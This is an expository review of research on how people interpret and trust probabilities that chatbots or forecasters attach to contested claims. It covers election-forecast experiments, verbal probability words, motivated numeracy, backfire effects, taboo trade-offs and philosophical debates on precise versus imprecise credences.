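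The vote share and the chance of winning weren't strictly equivalent. Half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 1 point, and a candidate at 55% is almost certain to win. An 87% chance of winning with the same vote share implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. The two differ because Westwood and colleagues calculated the chance from the spread of individual polls and the margin from the smaller error in the polls' average. The mismatch probably didn't affect the answers, because people answered the same way with or without the margin of error. That also suggests people may overlook a range that a chatbot prints to show its uncertainty.

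Readers could make similar mistakes when a chatbot puts 70% on "the minimum wage rise reduced employment". They could take the figure for the share of economists who agree, or the share of employers who cut jobs. The election experiments didn't test these readings, but a chatbot can guard against them by saying what the 70% refers to and giving the likely number of jobs lost separately.

### Whether forecasts keep people from voting

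Westwood and colleagues also had 1,171 people play a voting game for five rounds. Players started with $15 and joined one of two teams at random in each round. Voting cost $1, and players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw made-up figures for their team's vote share and chance of winning.

Players voted less when the chance of winning was further from 50%. A 20-point gap reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a 40-point gap reduced it by 6.9. Vote shares had no detectable effect, but they varied only between 40% and 60%, which made an effect hard to detect. Their estimated effect per point was 0.13, not much smaller than the 0.17 for the chance of winning.

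Most forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a large lead in 2016, and she lost several states by less than 1 point. Westwood and colleagues therefore suggested that forecasts might have changed the outcome by keeping some of her supporters at home. Their evidence from real elections is weaker. In American surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote, but they may differ from other respondents in many ways.

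The statistician Andrew Gelman accepted that win probabilities make people expect lopsided results, but said he didn't know whether they affect turnout. He is generally sceptical of claims that small interventions have large effects on behaviour, though he noted that a small effect could swing a close election. Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, pointed out that the format of the forecast had no significant effect on intention to vote in their four studies of it (854 people, p = 0.13) or in Westwood and colleagues' survey. He added that the two formats create similar impressions when a race is close, which is when a few abstentions matter most.

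Messing replied that 93% of the people in the survey said they would vote, which left little room for a forecast to change their answers. Voting takes more time than saying you will vote, and the effect appeared once players in the game had to pay to vote. This explains why the surveys might miss an effect, but it doesn't show that real voters behave like the players.

A later experiment shows how much such games depend on their payoffs. Yang, Mortenson and colleagues (*In Dice We Trust*) took 498 people through ten simulated presidential elections each and found that turnout rose with the candidate's chance of winning. Among people who saw one of the displays, about 9% voted when their candidate had a 15% chance, and 97% when the chance was 85%. Under the game's rules, after the cost of voting, a voter ended up one coin better off than an abstainer if the candidate won and one coin worse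 off if the candidate lost. Voting was therefore a bet on the candidate, and it paid on average whenever the chance was above 50%. In the earlier game, a vote could pay for itself only by changing the result. We can't learn from either game how many people a real forecast would keep at home.

### What "likely" means to people and to chatbots

A chatbot could avoid some of these misreadings by using words instead of numbers, but people disagree about what the words mean. According to the headline of USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), chatbots "mean 80%" when they say "likely" while people hear 65%. The notice describes work by Mayank Kejriwal, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California. An intelligence analyst could call either figure "likely", but 65% is just below the climate panel's threshold for the word.

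The 15-point gap matches one in an earlier paper from Kejriwal's group. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) gave language models short passages containing 17 expressions such as "probable" and "little chance", and asked what probability each conveyed. They compared the answers with those from a survey of 123 people recruited through social media. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 for "probable" and "unlikely". The medians were the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

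These models are old, and 123 social media users are a poor sample of the public. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) compared 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. They asked each model ten times for the number that best matched each of 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar, usually slightly higher, numbers for most of them. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. People disagreed about "possible", with some taking it to mean almost no chance and others about 50%.

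Both papers mainly measure how a model interprets a probability word, which may differ from how it uses the word in its own writing. Petridis and colleagues came closer to testing use by giving each model a random number, asking for a matching word, and then asking in a separate query what number the word stood for. Most models gave a number close to the original, but a few did no better than chance, so readers can infer little about the probability when one of those models writes "unlikely".

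The choice between "likely" and "unlikely" can also bias an answer on a disputed claim. If the two words were exact opposites, the probabilities that people attach to them would add up to 100%, but in the human studies they add up to 85%. Suppose a chatbot's answer is that a wage rise probably didn't cost jobs. If people interpret the words in a political answer as they did in the studies, the average reader's probability of no job losses will be 15 points higher after reading "it is unlikely that the rise cost jobs" than after reading "it is likely that the rise did not cost jobs". A chatbot that tended to use one phrasing for left-friendly claims and the other for right-friendly ones would therefore skew readers' estimates toward one side without changing any of its underlying probabilities. A developer who used a model to check the wording would hardly notice the difference, because for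 the models the sum is about 96%.

A printed percentage avoids this problem, although people can still misunderstand what it refers to. Pairing a number with a word, as in "unlikely (about 20%)", may be safest because readers who skip one can use the other.

### How users judge a chatbot's confidence

People also judge how sure a chatbot is from parts of its answer unrelated to probability. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Mark Steyvers and colleagues showing that users overestimate how often language models are right, and that longer explanations make users more confident even when the answers are no more accurate. Human raters made a similar mistake with the written explanations in the Good Judgment Project. A developer who adds three paragraphs of reasons to "60%" may therefore make users think the probability is much higher.

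In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. Lower trust was an improvement here because people had been too ready to accept the AI's wrong answers, so it would be a mistake to count every loss of trust as harm.

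Users may treat a chatbot's admission of doubt about a contested political claim as evasion, particularly if they already think the chatbot favours the other side. Experiments on medical advice, where researchers can mark answers as right or wrong, can't show how often that happens.

### Dots, bars and falling balls

Forecasters have tried to show uncertainty more clearly with graphics. A quantile dotplot shows 100 equally likely outcomes as dots, so a candidate with a 73% chance wins in 73 of them. An interval display shows the range of likely vote shares as shaded bars. A "Plinko" display animates the dotplot as balls bouncing down a board of pegs, and the board is taller when the outcome is more uncertain.

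Readers can misunderstand these pictures too. Before running the study of the 2022 midterms reported in *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues interviewed 13 people about their early designs. Twelve mistook a dot or other graphic element for something real, such as a vote, a district or a poll. The team added a caption saying that each dot meant one possible election outcome. A chatbot that drew 100 dots for a claim about the minimum wage would need a similar caption, because readers could easily take the dots for workers or employers.

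Plain text did well in the simulated elections. Yang and colleagues presented each display as a separate forecasting website and, after each result, let people choose which site to use next. In the last of the ten elections in the first experiment, 44% chose text, 37% the dotplot and 18% the intervals. In later experiments, people chose the dotplot over Plinko by 66% to 34%, and text over the dotplot by 56% to 44%. The text gave the chance as a count, such as "wins 85 in 100 outcomes", which a chatbot can easily do. Although people favored some displays when choosing, they rated the sites about the same for accuracy, reliability and trustworthiness, at around 5 out of 7.

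The team also tested a way to correct for readers' distortions. It assumes that readers treat a stated probability *p* as Φ(*α* + *β*Φ⁻¹(*p*)), where *α* and *β* come from earlier experiments. If *α* is 0 and *β* is 1.5 (invented values), readers treat 71% as 80%, so a forecaster who wants them to act on 71% should display 64%.

On average, the correction had little or no effect on trust, and it would be a bad idea for a chatbot. An evaluator who scored the displayed 64% would be scoring a number that wasn't the model's estimate, and users who read probabilities correctly would get the wrong probability. It's also unclear which way people distort them. The correction assumes that people push probabilities towards 0 or 100%, but those who saw 87% in Westwood and colleagues' survey gave answers closer to 50% when asked for the candidate's chance.

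### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they expect it to make the public trust them less. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people, using facts about topics such as immigration and global warming. Participants read a figure on its own, with a numeric range, or with a verbal warning that the true figure might be higher or lower. One of the experiments took place on the BBC News website, with its readers.

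People noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a numeric range or as a verbal warning. The range did little to reduce trust in the figure or its source, while the warning reduced trust somewhat more. One plausible reason is that readers can see from a range how wrong the figure might be, but have to guess when told only that "there is some uncertainty". A larger international follow-up, with 10,519 participants, also found that a numeric range did little harm to trust.

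These results are encouraging for a chatbot that gives a range of effects, such as a loss of between zero and 2.7 million jobs, but less informative about one that gives a probability that a claim is true. Readers given a range around an immigration figure still learn roughly how many people came, whereas those given a 60% probability that immigration lowers wages learn that the claim may be false and don't get the fact they asked for. The speakers in these studies were also mostly official bodies or news organisations, and few researchers have repeated the test with an AI.

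The source of the uncertainty also matters. In a 2020 review of research on science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that numeric error ranges and probabilities tended to have neutral or positive effects, while disagreement among experts often had negative ones. Contested claims usually involve both. "About 35%, with a range of 20% to 45%" may therefore be received better than "economists disagree", even when their disagreement is the reason for the range. But a chatbot that hid the disagreement to keep its users' trust would withhold something they need to know.

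"Trust" can mean believing that a particular number is accurate, that its source is honest and competent, or that the field behind it can answer such questions at all. Someone might trust a chatbot in general but doubt its figure on the minimum wage, or accept the figure as a fair summary of economics but doubt that economics can answer the question.

In October 2022, before the midterms, Yang and colleagues surveyed 1,327 people in 15 states, then sent them to a website that showed real forecasts for their state's race for governor in one of four displays. On a seven-point scale, trust was 0.50 points higher than in the October survey after people saw a forecast that favoured the Democrat, and 0.82 points higher when it favoured the Republican. But the October survey asked about election forecasts in general, while the later one asked about the forecast on the screen, so some of the rise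 may only mean that people trusted this forecast more than forecasting as a whole. The study also had no comparison group that saw no forecast.

When people explained their trust or distrust, they mentioned all three. Some doubted the polls, some thought nobody can forecast elections, and others didn't know who ran the website. About 10% of responses to a question about the forecasters' purpose suggested an improper motive, such as promoting a political agenda or discouraging voting. A chatbot can't fix that kind of distrust by displaying the probability better, because what people distrust is the company providing it.

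### When the less probable outcome happens

In 2016, FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 71% chance of winning the presidency. When Donald Trump won, many people decided that forecasters had failed, although even a well-calibrated forecaster's favourites sometimes lose.

The midterm study's forecasts favoured the eventual winner in 14 of the 15 states, missing only in Nevada. Yang and colleagues estimate that people's belief in the forecast's accuracy and reliability there was 0.28 points lower on a seven-point scale than it would have been after a correct forecast, and that their emotional trust was 0.22 points lower. These losses are small, but they come from a single state and a website with no established reputation, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a famous forecaster gets a presidential election wrong.

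After the election, 38% of people's explanations for trusting or distrusting the forecast mentioned that it had matched the result. Fewer than 1% considered the probability of winning that the forecast had given. Most people who cited the match were apparently judging the forecast as simply right or wrong.

The simulated elections show the harm from this habit more clearly. Each participant saw forecasts that ranged from 5% to 94% for the Democrat, and the favourite lost in two of the ten elections. If the probabilities were accurate, the favourite should have lost about 2.5 times, so the forecaster did as well as promised. Trust still depended on whether each favourite won. People gave higher ratings and were more likely to stay with the same website when the forecast was correct, or when it favoured their own candidate. Yang and colleagues tried to limit the loss of trust by marking the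 actual result on the original display, to show that it had been among the possible outcomes. On average this had little effect, and it sometimes lowered trust, perhaps by reminding people of the miss. The experiment paid people according to who won, which may have encouraged them to treat a 70% forecast as a promise.

A chatbot that answers many questions will often rate a claim as likely that proves false. If it gives 70% to each of ten unrelated claims, there is a 97% chance that at least one will prove false. Users who see that one may switch to a rival that hedged, even if the rival's answers were less useful. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to give probabilities only on nearly settled questions, which would improve the chatbot's reputation but withhold probabilities where users need them most.

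The chatbot can at least prepare users by writing "about 70%, so I expect to be wrong on three in ten claims like this" when it gives the number. The experiments tested explanations given after the result, so it's unknown whether an early warning works better. A public record of the chatbot's past 70% claims would also help, because a user who has just seen a miss could check whether more than about three in ten were wrong.

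For most causal claims, users never see a result that shows the probability was wrong, so they have to judge it by something else. Before the midterms, the most common reason people gave for trusting a forecast was that it agreed with what they already knew or believed. When a claim never resolves, users never get a result that could replace that reason.

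## Whether numbers change the minds of people with a political stake

People who judge a probability by whether it agrees with their beliefs may never change their minds because of it. A well-known theory predicts this for facts that have come to signal party membership, and predicts that people who are good with numbers will resist the most. Later experiments support a weaker form of the first prediction and mostly contradict the second.

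### Identity-protective cognition

Identity-protective cognition is the hypothesis that people weigh evidence so as to keep the beliefs of their own group. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explain why this could make sense for an individual. One voter's opinion about gun control has no effect on the crime rate, so being wrong does that voter no harm, but disagreeing with friends and colleagues about it can do a great deal. The theory applies only to the few facts that mark which side someone is on. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, so a chatbot that gave a probability for that would meet no special resistance.

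The rival view is that people disagree because they find the evidence hard to understand. If so, partisans who are good with numbers should disagree less than other partisans. They could disagree more if people use that skill to defend their group's beliefs.

### The skin cream and the handgun ban

To test this, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question numeracy test and a table of invented results. Some people read that the table came from a study of cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, give the numbers:

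| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Other people saw the same four numbers presented as the results of a skin-cream trial, with patients in place of cities and "rash got worse" and "rash got better" in place of the crime headings. Half the people in each group saw the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer.

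Crime increased in 223 of 298 cities with a ban and in 107 of 128 cities without one. Most people see that 223 is much larger than 107, or than the 75 cities with a ban where crime did not increase, and conclude that the ban increased crime. The correct method is to compare proportions. Crime increased in 75% of cities with a ban and 84% of cities without one, so cities with a ban did better.

Overall, 59% of people got the answer wrong. More numerate people did better when the data were about a skin cream, whatever the result. When the data were about a handgun ban, numeracy helped mainly if the right answer suited the person's politics. The table shows estimates from Kahan and colleagues' statistical model of how much more likely a person who got seven numeracy questions right was to read the handgun data correctly than a person who got three right.

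| | Right answer suits own side | Right answer suits the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | +32 points | +11 points |
| Conservative Republicans | +21 points | +3 points |

Partisans were more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the more numerate. Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that people stop at the easy answer if they like it, and otherwise do the harder calculation if they can.

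The pattern was similar on both sides of politics, but the evidence for it was weak because the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points.

### What survived replication

*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team, in Australia, that replicated the result, six that failed to, and three with mixed findings. Defenders of the original study blamed the failures on small or unrepresentative samples, and a 2017 guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project questioned whether one of the failed attempts was a convincing replication.

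Stagnaro and colleagues answered these complaints with a preregistered experiment on 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population. One of the original authors had agreed beforehand that the panel was suitable. The experiment used the original numbers and five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was larger among the less numerate (19 points) than among the more numerate (2 points), though that difference could be chance.

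Smaller studies also found little sign of the original pattern. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 people recruited online and found that more numerate people were more polarised when grouped by their earlier opinion on the topic, but not when grouped by political identity. Both results are less secure because they registered their plan only after analysing data from the first 429 people.

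What remains is a modest bias towards one's own side, which skill with numbers neither cures nor makes worse.

Presentation affected accuracy more than politics did in Yu and Opfer's study. Accuracy was 75% higher when they replaced each row of the table with a proportionally divided line, whether or not the result suited the reader. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, report that political bias dropped significantly when they simplified the problem. A chatbot can simplify the numbers by writing "crime rose in 75% of cities with a ban and 84% of those without" instead of listing the four counts.

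### Prior beliefs as a rival explanation

A reader without any loyalty to defend may also treat a welcome study more kindly than an unwelcome one. Suppose two people agree that 70% of studies are sound and that a flawed study is equally likely to come out either way. One is 90% sure that handgun bans increase crime, and the other is 90% sure that they reduce it. A new study finds that bans reduce crime. (The figures are invented, and the example ignores the possibility of no effect.)

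For the first person, the chance that the study is sound and reached this result is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the chance that it is flawed and reached it is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The probability that the study is sound is therefore

0.07 / (0.07 + 0.15) ≈ 32%.

The second person's probability that the study is sound is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.15) ≈ 81%. Both people have followed Bayes' rule, though an observer might accuse the first of bias for calling the study probably flawed. The first person's credence that bans reduce crime has risen from 10% to 39%.

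Differences in how much people trust the source have a similar effect. A user who thinks a chatbot's maker favours the other party has a reason to discount the chatbot's figures, and whether that reason is good depends on the maker's record.

Participants in the table experiment were asked what the data showed, not whether the study was sound, so their prior beliefs should have been irrelevant. But people who aren't sure of their arithmetic may reasonably check it again when the answer surprises them. In a result that fits this explanation, Kahan and colleagues found that people with average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban increased crime. They suggest that many people of all political views expected the ban not to work.

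Stagnaro and colleagues measured what people believed about each topic beforehand. Adjusting for those beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1. This suggests that prior beliefs don't fully explain the effect, although a survey question measures them imperfectly, so some of their influence may remain in the 8.1 points.

Separating the two explanations properly requires knowing how far an unbiased person would have moved. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand recorded people's credences on partisan questions, gave them clues of known reliability, and compared their new credences with those required by Bayes' rule. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the required credences, and there was little sign that they used their ability to favour their own side.

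The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment that made prior beliefs irrelevant. He asked people to estimate a figure, such as a crime statistic, so that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be higher or lower. He then told them that it was higher, or that it was lower, and asked whether this message came from a source that always tells the truth or one that never does. Because participants considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely, either message was as probable from the honest source as from the dishonest one, so the Bayes factor was 1 and an unbiased person would learn nothing about the source. Participants nevertheless thought that messages favourable to their party were more likely to be true, on topics including crime, immigration and gun laws, which is good evidence that some political bias is real.

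### Facts that move both parties

People who weigh evidence with a bias could still move toward the truth. A backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief, would be worse. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested for the effect on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, and found no correction that backfired.

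Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock looked for backlash in people's opinions as well. In three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, they gave people evidence or arguments for one side and found no group that moved the other way. People on both sides usually shifted a little toward what they were shown, so they stayed about as far apart as before. A developer therefore has little reason to fear that stating a probability will harden the opinions of people who dislike it.

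### Factual beliefs and policy views

Correcting a person's factual beliefs often doesn't change their related political opinions. During the 2016 campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood showed people Donald Trump's claims about rising crime, in some cases with FBI statistics that contradicted them. The statistics made people's beliefs about crime more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, but didn't change how they felt about Trump.

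Americans overestimate how many immigrants live in the country. In seven experiments over eleven years, Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin found that giving people the correct number reduced their estimates but did little to change their views on immigration. One possible reason is that people who dislike immigration guess high because they dislike it, in which case the wrong number was never the basis of their opinion.

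A correction can succeed without changing policy views, because those views also depend on values. Judging a chatbot's probabilities by whether users changed their policy views would test persuasion, and would reward the chatbot for pushing people towards one side.

### Paying people to be accurate

Some of the partisan disagreement in surveys is insincere. People asked whether unemployment rose under the other party's president may say yes to criticise the president, even if they suspect the answer is no. John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber tested this by offering small payments for correct answers to such factual questions. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank by more than half. When they also paid people a smaller amount for saying they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%.

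Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood offered some people money to report accurately what the data in Kahan and colleagues' table showed, and part of the apparent bias disappeared. Some people had read the table correctly but given the answer they preferred. However, those paid to report unwelcome results also judged the study less credible, so the bias partly moved to their assessment of the study.

Payment may also lead people to give the answer they think the researcher will mark as correct, whatever they believe, so these experiments can overstate how much partisans agree. Still, they show that a user who tells a pollster that a chatbot's figure is nonsense may privately have taken some notice of it.

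### Two people who both move towards 60%

Most of these experiments gave people evidence for one side, whereas a probability in the middle of the scale can pull opposing partisans in opposite directions. Suppose a chatbot puts 60% on the claim that a wage rise reduced youth employment. Ana's credence was 90% and Ben's was 20%. Each gives the chatbot's figure one-third of the weight and their own two-thirds:

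Ana: (2 × 90% + 60%) / 3 = 80%

Ben: (2 × 20% + 60%) / 3 ≈ 33%.

Both have taken the chatbot seriously, and the gap between them has narrowed from 70 points to 47. They still disagree about whether the claim is more likely true than false. (All of these figures are invented.)

Averaging is sensible if the chatbot's estimate is based on a body of evidence that Ana and Ben each know only in part. If the chatbot instead reports one new study with a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favour of the claim, both should raise their probabilities. Ana's odds go from 9 to 13.5, a probability of 93%, and Ben's go from 0.25 to 0.375, a probability of 27%. Ana would be right to end up further from 60% than she began, but a researcher who counted only convergence as open-mindedness would mark her down for it. Both the chatbot's answer and the researcher's analysis therefore need to make clear whether the number is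 a summary of the evidence or a new piece of it.

### Whether making forecasts moderates people

Stating probabilities may affect people differently from reading them. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes proposed that forecasting tournaments make people more moderate, because participants have to turn slogans into probabilities and then see their errors accumulate. Their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), compares tournaments with other ways to encourage humility, such as asking people to explain how causes produce their effects.

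Good Judgment summarises a study of a two-year forecasting tournament on events in American domestic politics. Compared with people who didn't forecast, those who actively took part reportedly held less polarised policy preferences and thought the other side was more moderate. The company's summary gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so it doesn't show whether they were large enough to matter.

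Comparing active forecasters with other people can mislead even if people are invited at random, because those who keep forecasting for two years may have been more curious and moderate to start with. A tournament also combines stating probabilities with research, scoring, feedback and competition, and any of these could cause a difference between the groups.

Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people became more moderate after trying to explain how a policy worked. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio failed to reproduce the result in three preregistered attempts, which is a further reason for caution about whether such exercises change people's minds.

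In *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare*, Chen (2023) randomly assigned 518 participants to sets of five supposed teammates who either resembled one another or varied widely. Participants forecast trends such as poverty and carbon dioxide levels, then saw their teammates' forecasts and reasons. Those with similar teammates revised their forecasts more often and afterwards rated conservatives more warmly than those with varied teammates did, though ratings of liberals and moderates didn't differ significantly. Because everyone made forecasts, the study can't show how forecasting itself affects political attitudes.

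### When the number comes from an AI

In a 2025 study by Philipp Schoenegger, Tetlock and others, 991 people answered six forecasting questions with the help of a chatbot. Some used an advanced model that discussed forecasts and offered its own, while a control group used a weaker model that gave no predictions. People with the advanced model made forecasts that were about a quarter more accurate than the control group's. This held even for a version that the researchers had told to be overconfident and ignore base rates, so people may not have noticed how good its advice was. The questions weren't chosen to divide the political parties. The two groups also used different models, so the gain can't be credited to the numbers alone.

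In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The chatbot argued against the theory using facts relevant to each person's reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. Because the chatbot was trying to persuade people with evidence and arguments, there is some reason to expect that giving them only a probability, such as "15%", would change their minds less.

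A researcher could test the effect of adding a probability by giving everyone the same summary of the evidence on a contested claim and showing a randomly chosen half the probability as well. Participants would state their own credence and their policy view before and after reading this material. As many claims should favour the left as the right. Some people may object to being asked for a number. Paying for accuracy would discourage insincere answers, but only on claims whose truth is eventually established.

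## Objections to giving a number, and the alternatives to one

Some people reject a probability without disputing the evidence behind it, because they think it is wrong to put any number on the question. Others accept numbers in principle but think a single percentage implies more knowledge than anyone has, or don't want millions of people getting the probability of a political claim from one company's software.

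### Sacred values and forbidden statistics

A sacred value is one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that weighing it against money seems shameful. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested how people react when someone does weigh a sacred value against money. In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. They were angrier with an administrator who thought for a long time (4.48 on a seven-point scale) than with one who decided quickly (3.23). When the administrator instead had to choose which of two sick children would get the only liver, people were less angry if the administrator thought for a long time.

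If the same is true of chatbots, readers who find a calculation offensive may object more to a careful one than to a quick one.

Tetlock and colleagues also studied "forbidden base rates", statistics that people should use according to Bayes' rule but that a community finds offensive. They told 199 students about an insurance executive who had classed three towns as high-risk and three as low-risk, based on how many houses suffered fire or burglary damage each year. The rate was 10% in the high-risk towns and less than 1% in the low-risk ones. Some students also learned that 85% of people in the high-risk towns were Black. The students then rated on a scale from 1 to 9 whether the executive should charge the same price in all six towns.

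Students with liberal views on race averaged 6.60 if they knew about the racial mix, compared with 4.94 for moderates who knew. Liberals were less insistent on equal prices when they heard nothing about race, or heard that the high-risk towns were mostly white. Conservatives didn't become harsher when the towns were Black. Liberals were no more likely than the others to dispute the risk figures, but more likely to say the company shouldn't use them, whether or not they were true.

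In another experiment, people played insurance agents and priced a policy for a homeowner in a high-risk zone. Some then learned that 70% of the zone's residents were Black and were allowed to change the price. Twenty-seven of 52 liberals lowered it, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Eleven people raised it, nine of them conservatives. Liberals who had unknowingly used the racially linked figures also expressed more interest in events such as a rally for racial equality, which Tetlock and colleagues interpret as an effort to reaffirm that they were fair-minded.

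Christian fundamentalists have reacted in the same way as egalitarians. They firmly rejected the claim, for example, that Jesus would have had a different personality if Joseph had left Mary, and they were angry with the author, though they didn't mind the same reasoning about ordinary families.

These experiments are more than 25 years old, many participants were students, and none was reading a chatbot's answer. Tetlock (2003) adds in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. A chatbot could therefore reduce offence by acknowledging what is at stake on each side. But reframing a trade-off could also manipulate people, because it can remove their anger without changing the trade-off itself.

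### Whether a well-supported belief can wrong someone

Philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational to refuse to use statistics about a group when judging one of its members. They discuss the case of John Hope Franklin, a Black historian who gave a dinner party at his Washington club in 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. If nearly all the other Black people in the building were staff, she had statistical evidence that he was too, but she still insulted him.

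Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even if the statistics behind it are accurate and the believer never acts on it, because people care what others think of them as well as how others treat them. A related view, called moral encroachment, holds that someone needs more evidence before believing a claim when a mistake would be morally worse.

Renée Jorgensen Bolinger thinks it is wrong to treat the conclusion as settled. Someone who assumes that a man at a school is a janitor, because most people of his ethnicity there are janitors, no longer allows for being wrong. Members of the group are then harmed by the same mistake repeatedly. On this account, a high credence that he is a janitor could be reasonable even though assuming it is not.

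Critics such as Georgi Gardiner reply that morality doesn't change what the evidence supports. People who hold these beliefs have often made an ordinary mistake, such as ignoring how a man is dressed or what he is doing, so the usual standards of evidence already count against their beliefs. If they have made no such mistake, a critic can still condemn their actions, such as giving a stranger orders without asking who he is.

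This dispute affects flat assertions more than probabilities. A chatbot that gives a claim an 80% probability hasn't ruled out that the claim is false, so Bolinger's criticism applies mainly to readers who round the figure up to "yes". The dispute also concerns beliefs about particular people, whereas most contested empirical claims are about policies, trends or events.

### Offence, error and harm

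A stated probability can offend people, be wrong or lead to harm, and developers need to treat these as separate problems. Suppose good surveys show that 2% of one group and 1% of another commit a burglary in a given year (these figures are invented). A chatbot could defensibly give a 95% probability that the first group has the higher rate. Some readers will be offended, but their offence isn't evidence that the probability is wrong.

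If the difference disappears among people of the same age and income, it would be wrong to conclude that belonging to the group causes burglary. The harm comes from how the rates are used, such as when a landlord turns away everyone in the first group even though 98% of them commit no burglary in a year. A chatbot can answer the question about the two rates and still refuse to estimate from group membership whether a particular tenant is a burglar.

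If developers withheld figures just because they cause offence, they would have to withhold those that offend conservatives, such as figures unflattering to gun owners or churchgoers, as readily as those that offend liberals. Withholding only the figures that one side dislikes would give users a slanted picture, even if every published number were accurate.

### False precision

Charles Manski calls unjustified exactness in policy analysis "incredible certitude". One of his examples is the CBO's preliminary estimate in March 2010 that the health care legislation then before Congress would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The CBO gave no range, although the result depended on how millions of people and employers would respond.

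Manski also describes "dueling certitudes", in which researchers make different strong assumptions and each report an exact answer. In 1975 Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution in the United States prevented about eight murders. Other researchers made different assumptions and found no deterrent effect. In 2012 a National Research Council committee that included Manski concluded that the existing studies couldn't show whether the death penalty raises the murder rate, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

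He explains this with a "law of decreasing credibility", under which a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. An analyst can always get a more exact answer by assuming more, as the worst-case bounds on crime trends showed.

This criticism applies less to a probability than to a flat prediction, because a probability such as 35% leaves open whether the claim is true. But the probability can still depend on an unstated assumption, such as that the published studies are representative.

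### Credences that are ranges

The philosopher James Joyce argues that when evidence is thin or ambiguous, a credence should be a range. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias might treat every possible bias as equally likely, which gives heads a 50% chance. The same assumption implies that the chance of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is 17/101, slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. The person has no evidence for such an exact opinion.

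Joyce compares a person's state of belief to a committee whose members each have an exact credence that fits the evidence. Each member updates on new evidence by Bayes' rule. If their credences range from 40% to 80% and a study has a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of the claim, the odds rise from 0.67 to 2 at the low end and from 4 to 12 at the high end, so the new range is 67% to 92%. A chatbot that started with a range of 0 to 100% could never narrow it, because no finite Bayes factor moves either end.

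Adam Elga argues that credences should be exact, because people whose credences are ranges may turn down free money. Imagine that someone's credence in a claim runs from 10% to 80%, and that person is offered two bets, one straight after the other:

- The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. At a credence of *p*, the first bet is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars and the second 25*p* − 10. Across the range, the first is worth between −$5 and +$12.50, and the second between −$7.50 and +$10. A person with this range of credences doesn't have to take either bet, so refusing both seems permissible. Anyone with an exact credence would take at least one, because the first is worth taking below 60% and the second above 40%.

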